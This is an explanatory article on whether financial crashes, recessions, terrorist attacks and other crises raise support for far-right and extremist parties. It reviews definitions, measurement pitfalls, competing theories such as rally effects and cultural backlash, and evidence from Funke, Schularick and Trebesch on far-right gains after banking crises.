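# Do economic and security crises empower extremist political movements?

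## What counts as a crisis, an extremist movement and a gain in power

Much of the interest in whether economic and security crises empower extremist political movements goes back to Germany, where the Nazi Party grew from a fringe party in 1928, before the Great Depression, to the largest in parliament by the summer of 1932. Many people infer from that case that hard or frightening times push voters to the extremes. Researchers who have studied other countries and crises disagree about whether this is generally true. They disagree partly about the facts, but also in large part because they define the terms differently. One researcher counts votes for far-right parties after a banking crash, another counts the decrees that a mainstream government issued after a bombing, and both describe their subject as what crises do to power. Even researchers who agree on what to count may disagree about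 how much of a change the crisis caused. The question has lately come up for artificial intelligence too, since a rapid upheaval in work, or a race between states for the technology, could be such a crisis.

### Kinds of crisis

A crisis is a sudden, widely recognised threat to livelihoods, safety or public order that seems to demand an urgent response. The decline of a mining region over thirty years does not qualify, though it may affect politics more than many crises do. A danger that nobody has noticed does not qualify either, because voters cannot react to it. A threat can qualify even if politicians have exaggerated its urgency.

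There is some evidence that suddenness itself matters. *Mapping the European Far Right in the 21st Century* (Georgiadou, Rori and Roumanias) studied voting in 266 regions of 28 European countries between 1999 and 2014. Immigration and unemployment reinforced each other in raising the vote for the most extreme parties where the immigrant share of the population had recently jumped. This did not happen where the share was merely high, and the estimate there pointed weakly the other way. One explanation is that people get used to their neighbours over time.

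Six kinds of crisis need separate treatment. A systemic financial crisis involves bank runs, large losses and failures or rescues across a country's banking sector. Other economic crises, such as recessions, bursts of inflation and sharp cuts in public spending, can happen without any bank failing. The other four are terrorist attacks, wars, epidemics and technological shocks, in which a new technology quickly displaces workers or upsets the balance between states. Technological shocks fit the definition least well because they often take years to unfold, and people disagree throughout about whether anything unusual is happening.

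The main reason to separate these crises is that voters assign blame differently in each. After a banking crash they can hold bankers and ministers responsible, whereas after an attack from abroad the government is the country's defender. An epidemic has no enemy behind it, but it gives the state a reason to control where people go. All six are therefore unlikely to have the same political effect. One crisis can also cause another, as when a pandemic or a war leads to a recession, which makes it harder to tell which of them influenced voters.

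### Party families

The most widely used terms for the far right come from the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde. In an interview with E-International Relations, he divided the far right into two groups. The extreme right rejects democracy itself, meaning popular sovereignty and majority rule. The radical right accepts elections and majority rule but opposes the liberal limits on them, such as minority rights, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

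Golden Dawn, a Greek neo-Nazi party, belongs to the extreme right. It sat in parliament from 2012 to 2019, and a court later convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. The University of Oslo's *Far right as a heterogeneous phenomenon* classes the Sweden Democrats and Alternative for Germany (AfD) as radical right, along with most far-right parties in European parliaments. The border between the two groups is not sharp. German courts have upheld the AfD's classification as a suspected extremist case, according to Dagens' *Far-right parties draw five times more votes in Europe than in 1995*. Scholars also disagree over whether a movement must be violent to count as extreme, according to the University of Oslo.

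Three other labels can apply on either side of this division. Far-left parties, of which the Communist Party of Greece is a clear example, reject the economic structure of capitalism and want a major redistribution of resources. A populist party divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Parties with almost any programme can be populist. *The PopuList* (Rooduijn, Pirro and colleagues, 2023), a database of European parties on which Mudde also worked, classes Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right Forza Italia as populist because he set "normal" Italians against an arrogant communist elite.

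A hardliner is a politician who favours force or refuses concessions in a conflict, and need not be an extremist. Margaret Thatcher, who led a mainstream democratic party, was a hardliner when she denied political status to Irish republican prisoners on hunger strike in 1981. Studies of terrorism often measure support for hardliners rather than extremists, so their results do not necessarily apply to extremist movements.

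An extremist movement is one that rejects democracy or would deny basic rights to some group. This definition is based on the movement's aims, whereas ideological fanaticism refers to how rigidly someone holds a belief. Golden Dawn meets the definition when it is applied strictly, but whether many radical-right parties do is disputed. Most statistical studies apply it more loosely because extreme parties are few and small. The economists Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, for instance, include radical-right parties in their far-right totals.

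The categories also come from Europe and fit poorly elsewhere. Mudde's definition centres on nativism, a xenophobic form of nationalism, but he concedes that nativism was never central for Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, whom almost everyone calls far right.

### Which parties a study counts

Rooduijn and colleagues define far-right parties as nativist and authoritarian. They call a party authoritarian if it believes in a strictly ordered society with severe punishment for breaches of authority. Their list covers 31 countries and every party that has won at least one seat or 2% of the vote in a national election since 1989. It groups radical and extreme parties together because the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, as The PopuList's *Country Reports* explain. The 2023 edition lists 112 parties as far right, and the team marked 16 as borderline for at least part of the period.

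Such decisions can change the totals a great deal. The Hungarian party Fidesz started out moderate and became radical, so at some point coders have to reclassify it as far right. Hungary's recorded far-right vote jumps that year, even if no voter switched party. The Austrian People's Party and the Dutch liberal party VVD have both hardened their positions on immigration, but The PopuList leaves them out on the ground that excluding outsiders is not the core of their ideology. That judgment is defensible, but a list that included them would add two established governing parties to the far right.

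The choice of category can change the direction of a trend. The far right's share of the European vote rose from 18.5% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2025, according to figures from the latest edition of the database, relayed by the Polish broadcaster Polsat News in *Skrajna prawica rośnie w siłę* (2026). The share of "anti-establishment" parties, which also include the far left and the remaining populists, appears to have fallen slightly over the same period, from 32% in The Irish Times' *Analysis shows one in three Europeans now votes anti-establishment* (2023) to just under 30% in the new figures. This comparison is rough, because the 32% comes from an older edition that may have classed some parties differently. *One-in-three European voters now support an authoritarian or populist party* (Stawiska, 2026) reports a share of one in three voters for a third list, of "authoritarian or populist" parties.

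Causes can also differ by category. Georgiadou and colleagues analysed the radical and the extreme right separately. Higher unemployment went with more votes for both. Economic growth lowered the extreme-right vote but did not change the radical-right vote, and greater income inequality went with more votes for the radical right and fewer for the extreme right. A study that pooled the two would obscure these differences, and its result would mostly describe the radical right, which is much the larger group.

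Matt Golder had already argued for separating the types in *Explaining variation in the success of extreme right parties in Western Europe* (2003), which covers 165 elections in 19 countries. He found that neofascist and populist parties depend on different factors. Immigration helped the populist parties whatever the level of unemployment, while unemployment mattered only when immigration was high. Georgiadou and colleagues instead find the clearest interaction between unemployment and immigration among the extreme parties, for which immigration seems to work through economic insecurity. But the two studies cover different decades, and Golder's countries are all in Western Europe. Both support the narrower point that a single "far-right vote" can hide two different reactions to the same economy.

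### Four meanings of "empower"

A crisis might bring a movement more votes, put it in office, or lead other parties to adopt its policies. It might also widen the powers of whoever governs, which need not help the movement.

A party can win many votes without entering government. Austria's far-right Freedom Party came first in the September 2024 election with 29% of the vote but could not find coalition partners, according to The Brussels Times' *The rise of the radical right in Europe*. The Sweden Democrats came second in Sweden's 2022 election and received no ministries, but Ulf Kristersson's government depended on their support and they had considerable influence on what it did.

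Far-right policies can also spread when mainstream parties adopt them. In E-International Relations, Mudde cites the Danish Social Democrats and the Dutch VVD, which now propose measures that only far-right parties proposed in the 1990s. He thinks the far right has had more influence on the political agenda than its vote would suggest. A researcher who looked only at far-right votes would miss this influence, and might record a defeat for the far right if some voters returned to a mainstream party that had copied the policy they wanted.

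The European Policy Centre (2026) finds that far-right parties tend to lose support after serving as junior coalition partners, whereas governments led by the far right have mostly kept or increased theirs. A party can therefore gain power by entering government while losing support among voters.

Wider government powers differ from the other kinds of gain because they may go to the extremists' opponents. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the Socialist president François Hollande declared a state of emergency, which let the police search homes and place people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. The National Front, the main far-right party, held no ministries. Counting this as evidence that crises empower extremists requires a further assumption, such as that a later, less scrupulous government will inherit the powers.

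Not every case fits the scheme. Eurozine's *The mainstreaming of the European far right* describes how the far-right Alliance for the Union of Romanians helped to vote Ilie Bolojan's government out of office in 2026. The party exercised real power while in opposition.

### Percentages, percentage points and causes

Votes are the easiest of the four to measure, so most of the numbers concern them. Gains in vote share are given either in percentage points or in percent, and people often confuse the two. A party that rises from 10% of the vote to 13% has gained 3 percentage points, and its share has grown by 30%, because 3 is 30% of 10. A party that goes from 1% to 1.3% has also grown by 30%, but few people would notice a gain of 0.3 points.

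Specialists sometimes confuse percentages with percentage points too. Georgiadou and colleagues call a rise in the immigrant share from 5% to 6% a "1% change", when it is one percentage point, or 20%. In a summary for general readers, *Is the resurgence of Europe's far right a cultural or economic phenomenon* (2019), they write that a 50% rise in unemployment from its median level adds 1.17% to the radical-right vote. They probably mean percentage points, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 11.17%. A literal 1.17% increase would take it to about 10.12%, a tenth of the effect.

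A party's vote share can also rise without the party gaining any voters. A party that wins 100,000 of a million votes has 10%. If turnout then falls to 770,000 and the party keeps its 100,000 votes, its share rises to 13%.

Causation is harder to establish. In Europe, comparing the vote before and after a crisis is almost certain to appear to show an effect, because the far right's share has risen for decades. Polsat News reports that it was 5.2% in 1995, 10.8% in 2015, 18.5% in 2022 and 23.5% in 2025. Matthijs Rooduijn, who leads the project, describes this as a decades-long development that has recently sped up. The far-right vote will therefore be higher some years after almost any event in that period, including one with no bearing on politics. Crises also do not strike at random. Badly governed countries may be more prone to both banking crashes and voter anger, in which case the two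 would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the crisis. They can do this with a natural experiment, a situation in which chance or circumstance exposes some people to an event but not others who are otherwise similar. In an invented example, the towns of Alder and Birch each have one local bank. Alder's bank fails because of bad overseas investments unrelated to the town, while Birch's survives. The table below gives invented figures for a far-right party's vote share in the elections before and after the failure.

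| Town | First election | Second election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (bank failed) | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
| Birch (bank survived) | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

Looking only at Alder would suggest that the bank failure added 6 points, while comparing the towns only at the second election would suggest 1. Difference-in-differences subtracts Birch's change from Alder's: (14 − 8) − (13 − 10) = 3 points. It uses Birch's change as an estimate of how Alder would have changed if its bank had not failed, and the subtraction removes the effects of both the general trend and Alder's lower starting point.

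This estimate assumes that, without the failure, the party's vote share would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both towns. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is more plausible if the towns' vote shares moved in parallel over several earlier elections. A serious study would also use many towns, not two. If the party would instead have grown by the same *percentage* in both towns, Alder would have reached 10.4% without the failure, and the effect would be 3.6 points.

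Another weakness, which matters especially for crises, is that the failure in Alder may also affect voters in Birch. If news of it frightened them into voting differently, part of the crisis's effect is in Birch's 3 points, and the method subtracts it. Difference-in-differences therefore measures the extra effect of being close to a crisis, which may be a small part of the total when the crisis shakes a whole country.

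Figures for towns or regions also don't show which residents changed their votes. Georgiadou and colleagues found more far-right voting where unemployment was higher, but when they estimated how individuals had voted, unemployed people supported both kinds of far-right party less than people with jobs did. The extra votes may have come from employed people who feared losing their jobs.

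## Four views of what crises do to politics

A comparison of towns like Alder and Birch might show that a bank failure added 3 points to a far-right party's vote, but it would not show why people reacted that way or whether they would react the same way to a bomb or an epidemic. Researchers trying to answer these questions usually start from one of four general accounts of how crises affect politics. Each account fits some famous cases well. The accounts also overlap, and the political scientist Larry Bartels, for example, holds parts of the last two.

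### Crises push voters to the extremes

Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco docker and self-taught philosopher, gave the best-known older statement of this view in *The True Believer* (1951). He thought that mass movements recruit frustrated people, especially those who have recently lost something. The newly poor remember a better life and resent losing it, while people who have always been poor are busy finding their next meal. A movement gives its recruits a new identity and an enemy to hate. Hoffer thought the doctrine hardly mattered, because someone ready to join one movement was usually ready to join a rival one. On this account, a crash is dangerous because it creates many newly poor people at once.

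In *Economic causes of populism*, the political scientist Yotam Margalit summarises the modern economic version, which he disputes. In this account, a financial crisis, a surge of imports or a new technology disrupts the labour market and leaves many people insecure. They lose trust in the political system and turn to populist parties that promise to break with it.

Distrust alone doesn't explain extremism, because a voter who is angry with the government can usually vote for the main opposition party. That is less attractive when both parties have governed recently or supported the same bank rescue. People also need someone to blame, and bankers, ministers and immigrants are easier to picture and hate than a fall in the value of mortgage securities. Whether the far left or the far right benefits probably depends largely on whether voters blame the rich or a minority.

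Some scholars think that populists cannot succeed without a crisis. *How to Perform Crisis* (Moffitt 2014) reviews their work. The Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau called some degree of crisis a necessary precondition for populism, and thought that Hitler would have stayed on the fringe without the slump of the 1930s. Kurt Weyland argued that Carlos Menem in Argentina, Fernando Collor in Brazil and Alberto Fujimori in Peru would have had little chance of winning power without deep crises. These claims give little help in predicting what the next crisis will do, because a crisis could be necessary even if nine crises in ten produced no successful populist.

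The political psychologist Karen Stenner offers a mechanism that does not depend on anyone losing money. She called it the authoritarian dynamic in 1997 and developed it in a book of that title. In her account, some people have a lasting predisposition to dislike difference, and they express it as open intolerance when they perceive a "normative threat". Threat therefore affects people differently, and those with the predisposition may seem fairly tolerant in calm times. "Authoritarian" here describes a temperament, and someone can have it without supporting an authoritarian party. *Authoritarianism*, an essay for the British anti-racist campaign group Hope not Hate, defines authoritarians as people who defend the boundaries, norms and authorities of their group, which they often define by race or nationality.

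A normative threat is a threat to what holds a group together. Daniel Stevens and Susan Banducci (2022) give the examples of people losing faith in established authorities and of those authorities disagreeing among themselves, in an abstract reproduced by the Illiberalism Studies Program at George Washington University. By that definition, a banking crash would be a normative threat if it discredited ministers, central bankers and economists together, but one person losing their job would not be.

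Stevens and Banducci also complicate the theory. They found that perceptions of normative threat had more effect on views about Brexit among people with strong authoritarian predispositions, while fears about the economic and cultural effects of immigration had more effect among people with weak ones. A crisis may therefore radicalise different voters depending on what it seems to threaten.

The predisposition appears to be common. According to Pacific Standard's *Authoritarianism*, Stenner and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt estimated from a late-2016 survey that about a third of white respondents in 29 liberal democracies were authoritarian to some degree. If so, a crisis could make many voters intolerant without changing their character.

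Hoffer and Stenner would both expect extremists to gain after a serious crisis, but they differ on what happens next. In Hoffer's account, recruits acquire a new identity, which they may keep after the economy recovers. In Stenner's, authoritarians should calm down once they trust the authorities again, although a politician who keeps telling them that the nation is falling apart could delay this for a long time.

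### Crises push voters towards the government

Gallup found that George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to 90% within two weeks. Bush had not changed his policies on taxes or schools. His intelligence agencies had just failed to prevent the deadliest terrorist attack in history, so on the first view, one might have expected voters to turn against him.

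The American political scientist John Mueller named this pattern the rally-round-the-flag effect in 1970, in a study of the popularity of presidents from Truman to Johnson. He counted an event as a rally point only if it was international, involved the United States and its president directly, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He left out domestic events such as riots, strikes and scandals because they divide a country at least as often as they unite it, and gradual developments because they do not hold the public's attention as sudden events do.

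A president's approval can rise in a crisis even if he handles it badly. John F. Kennedy's approval peaked after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that his administration sponsored in 1961. Mueller warned against attributing this peak entirely to the crisis. He thought presidents normally lose popularity because each decision offends some group, and the offended groups add up. Kennedy had been in office only three months and had not yet offended many people.

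Rallies have two main explanations. The patriotic one is that people who feel their nation is in danger identify with it more strongly and support its leader as its representative. Criticising the leader starts to feel disloyal. If so, approval should rise most among people who disapproved of the leader before, since supporters have little room to become more favourable.

The other explanation, which the political scientist Richard Brody did most to develop, is that voters hear almost no criticism of the president in the first few weeks of a foreign crisis, so many of them conclude that he must be doing well. The government has most of the information at that stage. Opposition politicians do not know enough to contradict it, or are afraid of looking unpatriotic, so they keep quiet or offer support. Journalists report what leading politicians are saying, so their coverage contains little criticism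 either.

Brody's explanation implies that a rally will be small or absent if the opposition attacks the government from the start. The patriotic explanation implies that such attacks will have little effect on the rally, or will hurt the opposition. The two are difficult to separate in practice, since opposition politicians may keep quiet because they see the public rallying. A researcher would then find elite consensus alongside every large rally even if the consensus did not contribute to it.

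The two explanations also differ on why rallies fade. If patriotism causes the rally, support declines as the danger recedes and people go back to judging the government on issues such as prices and hospitals. If elite consensus causes it, support declines when the opposition starts criticizing the government again, perhaps after casualties mount or an inquiry finds mistakes. In either case, support also declines because most of the president's new supporters disliked him a month earlier and still have the same objections. George H. W. Bush reached 89% approval in Gallup's polls after the Gulf War in early 1991 but lost the November 1992 election.

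*The Rally 'Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of the research, reports that the accumulated evidence suggests leaders have few incentives to start foreign crises to get a rally. Many people suspect leaders of doing this because rallies look so useful, but the finding is plausible, since a rally may be gone by the next election.

Crises may also make voters more cautious, which can help mainstream parties whether or not they are in government. Someone whose savings are at risk may not want an untried party running the central bank. This argument could also apply to economic crises, which lack the foreign enemy that Mueller's rally effect requires. It is weaker than the argument for the rally effect, because voters with little left to lose have little reason to be cautious.

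Holders of this view therefore expect that, in the short run, a crisis will help whoever governs, including extremists if they are in office. A popular government can also obtain emergency powers more easily, and if the ratchet effect is real, it will keep some of them.

### Elites and institutions decide

Some researchers think both of these views overstate the role of voters. They argue that crises make many people unhappy in many countries, but what happens next depends on party leaders, presidents, generals and electoral rules.

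In *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times*, Bermeo (2003) tested the belief that citizens abandon democracy in hard times. She studied twenty cases in which democracies came under strain or collapsed, mostly in interwar Europe and in Latin America. She found that people's political preferences were surprisingly stable, with Germany an exception. Democracies collapsed mainly because political elites polarised themselves and mistook the actions of a few people for the preferences of the many. A minister who sees rival militias fighting in the street may well conclude that the country has gone to the extremes, even though most citizens would vote as they did last time.

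Bermeo also argues that apparent polarisation in election results often has causes other than voters switching sides. Extremists may gain because the franchise widens, established politicians defect to them, or people who never voted start to do so. Suppose that a million people vote and 50,000 of them (5%) choose an extremist party. Before the next election another 500,000 people gain the vote, and 150,000 of them choose that party. Its share rises to 13.3% (200,000 of 1.5 million), though no one has switched sides. A rising extremist vote therefore does not by itself show that many voters have switched sides, but it can still give the party more power, because its seats count the same whoever voted for it.

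One of her most consistent findings, as Bartels describes it in Democracy Paradox's *Larry Bartels Says Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), is that people generally did not vote authoritarians into power but were passive once authoritarians had taken it. They often gave the new regime tacit support if things seemed to be going well.

Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) that landowners, industrialists and others with much to lose from mass suffrage could accept it if they had a party strong enough to win elections. British Conservatives had such a party, with local associations and professional organisers, and its leaders could keep their own radicals in check. German conservatives had a weak party that relied on outside pressure groups, and in 1928 the nationalist press magnate Alfred Hugenberg took it over and moved it further to the right.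 Ziblatt's account implies that a slump is much more dangerous where the centre-right is weak, because its leaders may turn to extremists for the voters they lack. Conservatives around President Hindenburg did this when they helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933.

Bartels extends the argument to present-day Europe. He analysed surveys from 23 European countries between 2002 and 2019, according to CDDRL's *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, a summary of his Stanford University talk. Trust in politicians, satisfaction with democracy and support for European integration showed no significant change overall. In the Democracy Paradox interview, he says he expected to find danger signs all over Europe after the euro crisis but did not. Attitudes to immigration had become more favourable over two decades, mostly because younger people were replacing older ones. He concludes that populists draw on long-standing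 discontent and that talk of a new wave is mistaken.

If discontent is roughly constant, something else must explain why populist parties do better in some places and years than in others. Bartels (2025), in *The populist phantom*, points to leadership, scandals in rival parties and electoral systems. Switzerland has unusually high trust in politicians and satisfaction with the economy, yet the Swiss People's Party has won between 25% and 30% of the vote in each of the last six elections. In Spain, the euro crisis pushed unemployment to 26%, but no viable right-wing populist party appeared. Vox broke through only in 2019, when economic discontent had eased but corruption convictions and a chaotic Catalan referendum had damaged Spain's conservative People's Party.

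Hungary is Bartels's clearest example of political leaders endangering democracy. In the interview, he says that Viktor Orbán did not campaign as an authoritarian in 2010 and that voters were replacing a Socialist government discredited by a scandal. The electoral system turned his party's 53% of the vote into two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán used them to change the constitution and the courts. He adopted harsh anti-immigrant rhetoric only in 2015, during the refugee crisis.

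Bartels's evidence is limited because his surveys end in 2019. He also estimates that the right-wing populist vote has risen by an average of less than half a percentage point a year since 2000, well below the roughly 1.3 points a year that figures from Matthijs Rooduijn's team imply for the far right between 2015 and 2025. The two measures cover different parties and average them differently, but 5 points of the increase in Rooduijn's figures came after 2022, and we cannot infer its cause from stable attitudes up to 2019.

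The other gap is that people can hold an opinion for twenty years but care about it much more in some years than in others. Someone who has always wanted less immigration might vote on taxes in 2013 and on immigration in 2017. Average attitudes would be the same in both years, but the refugee crisis would have changed that person's vote. Bartels could reply that politicians and journalists strongly influence which issues voters think about.

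Moffitt takes that idea furthest, arguing that populists help to turn failures into crises. He borrows the distinction from the political scientist Colin Hay. A failure, such as a bankrupt bank or an overcrowded hospital, becomes a crisis only once people see it as a symptom of something larger that demands action. Populists pick a failure, link it to others and warn that time is short. Then they blame an elite or minority, spread the message through the media and offer a simple remedy under their own strong leadership. Populists who have built a career on a crisis then have to keep it going or find another, whereas a mainstream government managing a debt crisis wants it to end.

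Pauline Hanson's first speech to the Australian parliament, in 1996, made her famous and followed much of this pattern. She presented unemployment, foreign debt, welfare for Aboriginal Australians, the United Nations and much else as a single crisis of multiculturalism, and said the country had 10 to 15 years to turn things around.

Performances can also fail, and a real crisis may be the cause. New Democracy, a Swedish anti-immigration party, collapsed in the 1994 election largely because a severe recession had turned voters' attention to jobs and the welfare state. In 2012 the Dutch politician Geert Wilders switched his campaign from Islam to the euro crisis, and his party lost nine seats. These cases are evidence against the view that hard times automatically help the far right.

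Moffitt goes too far, though, when he makes the performance of crisis part of what populism is. Every populist would then perform crisis by definition, and the claim could not be tested. *Performing Crisis*, a study of Donald Trump and the Republican Party during COVID-19, describes a populist in office who consistently played down a crisis. Moffitt's narrower point is more useful. Politicians influence how voters interpret a bank failure, although they cannot undo the bank's losses by describing them differently.

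### Slower change matters more

The fourth view is that extremist movements gain support from social changes that take decades, so researchers who study crises are looking at the wrong timescale. Its most influential version is *Cultural Backlash* (2019) by Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart. They argue that people who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War came to care more about self-expression, equality and the environment, and less about order and material security. The spread of university education, the growth of cities and immigration reinforced this shift. As liberal generations replaced older ones, social conservatives realized they were no longer the majority, and some turned to authoritarian populists who promised to restore what they had lost. Older people are also more likely to vote, so they make up a larger share of voters than of the population.

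Rebechi and Rohde (2022) distinguish two forms of this argument. In one, people react against progressive values, and in the other, against the loss of their group's dominance. The second could explain why someone with fairly liberal views on divorce or homosexuality might still support a nativist party. Both forms are consistent with Bartels's finding that Europeans have become more favourable to immigrants on average, because the backlash comes from the side that is shrinking. Bartels thinks cultural concerns explain support for populist parties better than economic grievances do.

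Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, makes the most careful case against economic explanations. He does not deny that economic shocks win votes for populists, but he argues that people confuse two kinds of importance. A factor has *outcome significance* if it changes who wins, and *explanatory significance* if it accounts for much of the winner's support.

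Brexit shows that a factor can decide a vote while explaining little of the winning side's support. Leave won the 2016 referendum with 52% of the vote. Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism*, a later essay that restates the argument, reports an estimate that competition from Chinese imports shifted the vote by about 4 percentage points. If those points all went to Leave, it would have lost with 48% without the imports, so the imports decided the result. But they would account for only 4 of Leave's 52 points, or about one Leave voter in thirteen, leaving the other 48 points unexplained.

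The same essay cites a study of 25 countries in which economic insecurity accounted for about 7.4% of the populist vote, even including its indirect effects. Margalit adds that voters who dislike immigration mostly do so for reasons unrelated to their own wages or jobs, so their votes shouldn't be counted as economic. He grants that the financial crisis probably contributed to populism by making elites look incompetent, but he calls it a trigger, not a root cause. In *Populism in Europe*, Mudde (2021) similarly describes crises as "often catalysts" of populism.

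Even a factor that explains only a small part of the vote can decide an election, and so who governs. Margalit accepts this. In his 2019 column he cites estimates that Trump would have lost Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. But he notes that under proportional representation, extra votes for the far right often come from other right-wing parties and leave the balance between left and right unchanged, and that where each district elects a single member, many districts are so safe that a few points make no difference.

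A reply that matters more for the study of crises is that Margalit asks what explains the *level* of populist support, while researchers studying a crisis usually want to explain a *change* in it. A review of 36 studies, quoted by the Illiberalism Studies Program, attributes about a third of recent surges in populism to economic shocks and insecurity. This estimate and the 7.4% figure could both be right. If a party rises from 10% to 13% of the vote and a crash causes 1 point of the rise, the crash explains a third of the surge but under 8% of the party's vote.

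Another of Margalit's arguments is less convincing. The Equitable Growth essay points out that if only a fifth of a party's voters are working class, working-class economic anxiety can explain at most a fifth of its support. This is true, but the limit does not apply to economic anxiety in general. A crash can also frighten people who keep their jobs and incomes, as the regional results of Georgiadou and colleagues suggest, and a survey that defines insecurity by low income or unemployment will not count them as insecure.

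The deepest disagreement is over whether economic insecurity or cultural discontent comes first. The economists Luigi Guiso, Helios Herrera, Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno argue that economic insecurity makes people distrust parties and resent immigrants, and that these attitudes then lead them to vote for populists. In a passage quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *There is a cultural channel causing people to vote for populism* (2017), they conclude that insecurity is the cause and acts through culture. Margalit thinks the reverse process is underrated, in which people unhappy about social change also become gloomier about the economy. A survey taken at one moment cannot settle this, because both accounts predict that the same people will be anxious, distrustful and hostile to immigrants, but a natural experiment might. If attitudes to immigrants harden in Alder after its bank fails and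 stay the same in Birch, the economic shock must have come first in that case.

### Where the views part

The four views lead to different expectations about the next crisis. The table simplifies them.

| View | Which crises matter | Who gains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters go to the extremes | Those that cause losses or discredit the authorities | Extremist parties | Until losses and distrust ease, or longer |
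| Voters go to the government | Sudden threats, above all from abroad | Whoever is in office | Usually months |
| Elites decide | Those that politicians can exploit or mishandle | Depends on leaders, parties and rules | As long as the winners can entrench themselves |
| Slower change matters more | Few, except as triggers | Parties already rising | The trend outlasts the crisis |

The kind of crisis matters most for choosing between the first two views, but blame can also shift within a single crisis. If the public learns that ministers ignored a warning of a terrorist attack, the attack can discredit the authorities, and both Stenner's theory and Mueller's would apply. Researchers who sort events only into "economic" and "security" will miss this shift.

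Knowing who gains from a crisis does not always show which view is right. When Orbán's supporters became more hostile to immigrants after 2015, his party was both the government and a hardline party, so a rise in its support would have fitted the first and second views equally well. To tell these views apart, one needs cases in which extremists are in opposition when the crisis begins.

Studies can also disagree because they measure at different times. A poll one month after an attack might show a rally behind the government, while an election three years later might reflect the anger that followed. The economist Denis Ivanov asks why populism is still strong if the crash of 2008 and the refugee crisis of 2015 caused its rise, since both have abated. One possible answer is slow cultural change. Another is that parties that grew in a crisis have since gained money, staff and loyal voters.

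Finally, winning votes does not automatically give a party power. After Sweden's 2018 election, the Sweden Democrats held 62 seats, and neither the centre-left bloc (144) nor the centre-right alliance (143) had a majority. The mainstream parties negotiated for more than four months to avoid depending on the far right, and succeeded. In 2022, the Sweden Democrats had only eleven more seats, but Kristersson's government came to depend on them.

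## Financial crashes, recessions, inflation and austerity

The Sweden Democrats won 2.9% of the vote in 2006, before the global financial crisis, and 5.7% in 2010, after it. Over the same four years, the Dutch Party for Freedom rose from 5.9% to 15.5%. These gains suggest that economic trouble helps the far right, but most recessions in rich countries pass without such a surge. Economists have therefore tried to work out whether economic crises in general have this effect or only certain kinds.

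### Banking crashes and other downturns

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch carried out the most extensive study, *Going to Extremes* (2015). They collected the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 and matched them with 103 systemic financial crises. Their figures for the far right start only in 1919, because they could not find good enough sources to classify earlier parties.

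In their simplest comparison, far-right parties averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after, while the far-left share barely moved.

They then compared the years after a crisis with all other years in the same country, allowing for growth and inflation. The far-right share was 4.9 percentage points higher after crises since 1919, and 3.8 points higher since 1950. The estimate for the years between the world wars was 4.5 points, but its margin of error was so wide that it could be due to chance. Much of the interwar rise came from Germany and Italy. None of the estimates for the far left differed clearly from zero.

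A banking crash usually brings a recession, so these comparisons cannot show whether voters reacted to the failing banks or to the lost jobs and income. To separate the two, Funke and his co-authors classed a recession as financial if a systemic crisis broke out around the time the economy peaked, and as normal if none did. Financial recessions also tend to be deeper, so they picked out the worst normal recessions as "non-financial macro disasters". In these, income per person fell faster than in the average financial recession, which meant a fall of more than 3.35% a year before the Second World War and 2.55% after it.

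They tracked the vote after each type with local projections, a method that the economist Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005. A researcher using it runs a separate regression for each year ahead. The first estimates how far the vote has typically moved one year after the economy peaked, the second how far it has moved after two years, and so on. In simplified form, the regression for *h* years ahead is:

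100 × [log(vote share in year *t* + *h*) − log(vote share in year *t*)] = country effect + *a* × *F* + *b* × *N* + controls + error

*F* equals 1 if a financial recession starts from a peak in year *t* and 0 otherwise, and *N* is defined the same way for a normal recession. The controls are growth and inflation. The number *a* is the typical change in the far-right vote after a financial recession, and plotting *a* for years one to five shows the path of that change. Because the equation uses logarithms, it measures proportional change, so a rise from 2% to 3% counts as much as one from 20% to 30%.

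The table gives the estimates for year five in log points, which are close to percentages when the change is small. An increase of 33 log points is a rise of 39%.

| Type of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial recession | 32.8 | 38.1 | 35.6 |
| Normal recession | 7.5 | 22.4 | 8.6 |
| Non-financial disaster | 11.6 | 25.6 | 28.9 |

Since 1950, normal recessions have made little difference to the far right's vote share. The estimated 8.6% relative increase is not statistically significant, and it would raise a 6% vote share by about half a percentage point. Between the wars, however, the far right gained substantially in every type of downturn.

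The evidence that financial crashes differ from other severe economic shocks in their political effects is weaker than the evidence that they differ from normal recessions. Funke and colleagues write in their abstract that they do not see similar political dynamics after severe non-financial shocks. In their post-war results, however, the difference is significant at the 5% level only in year two, and by year five the estimates are 35.6 for financial crashes and 28.9 for other severe shocks. The estimate for other shocks is very imprecise because such shocks are rare, and it is compatible both with no effect and with one twice as large. The post-war data therefore can't rule out that a sufficiently deep slump of any kind helps the far right.

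Support for governments differs more clearly between the two kinds of crisis. After post-war financial crises, governing parties' vote share was 4.4 points lower than in other years, opposition parties' share was 3.5 points higher, and parliaments had one more party on average. After non-financial disasters, support for the government rose in the third and fourth years. This looks like a slow rally effect and suggests that voters forgive a government for an oil shock more readily than for a banking crash. The number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also more than doubled after financial crises, from about 1.2 a year per country to just under 3, but stayed roughly flat after non-financial disasters.

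### Where the 30% comes from

The best-known result of this research is that the far-right vote rises by 30% after a financial crisis. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016), the journal version of the paper, repeats the figure. A 30% rise would take a far-right vote of 6% to about 8%, but in the raw averages it rose from 6% to 10%, an increase of two-thirds.

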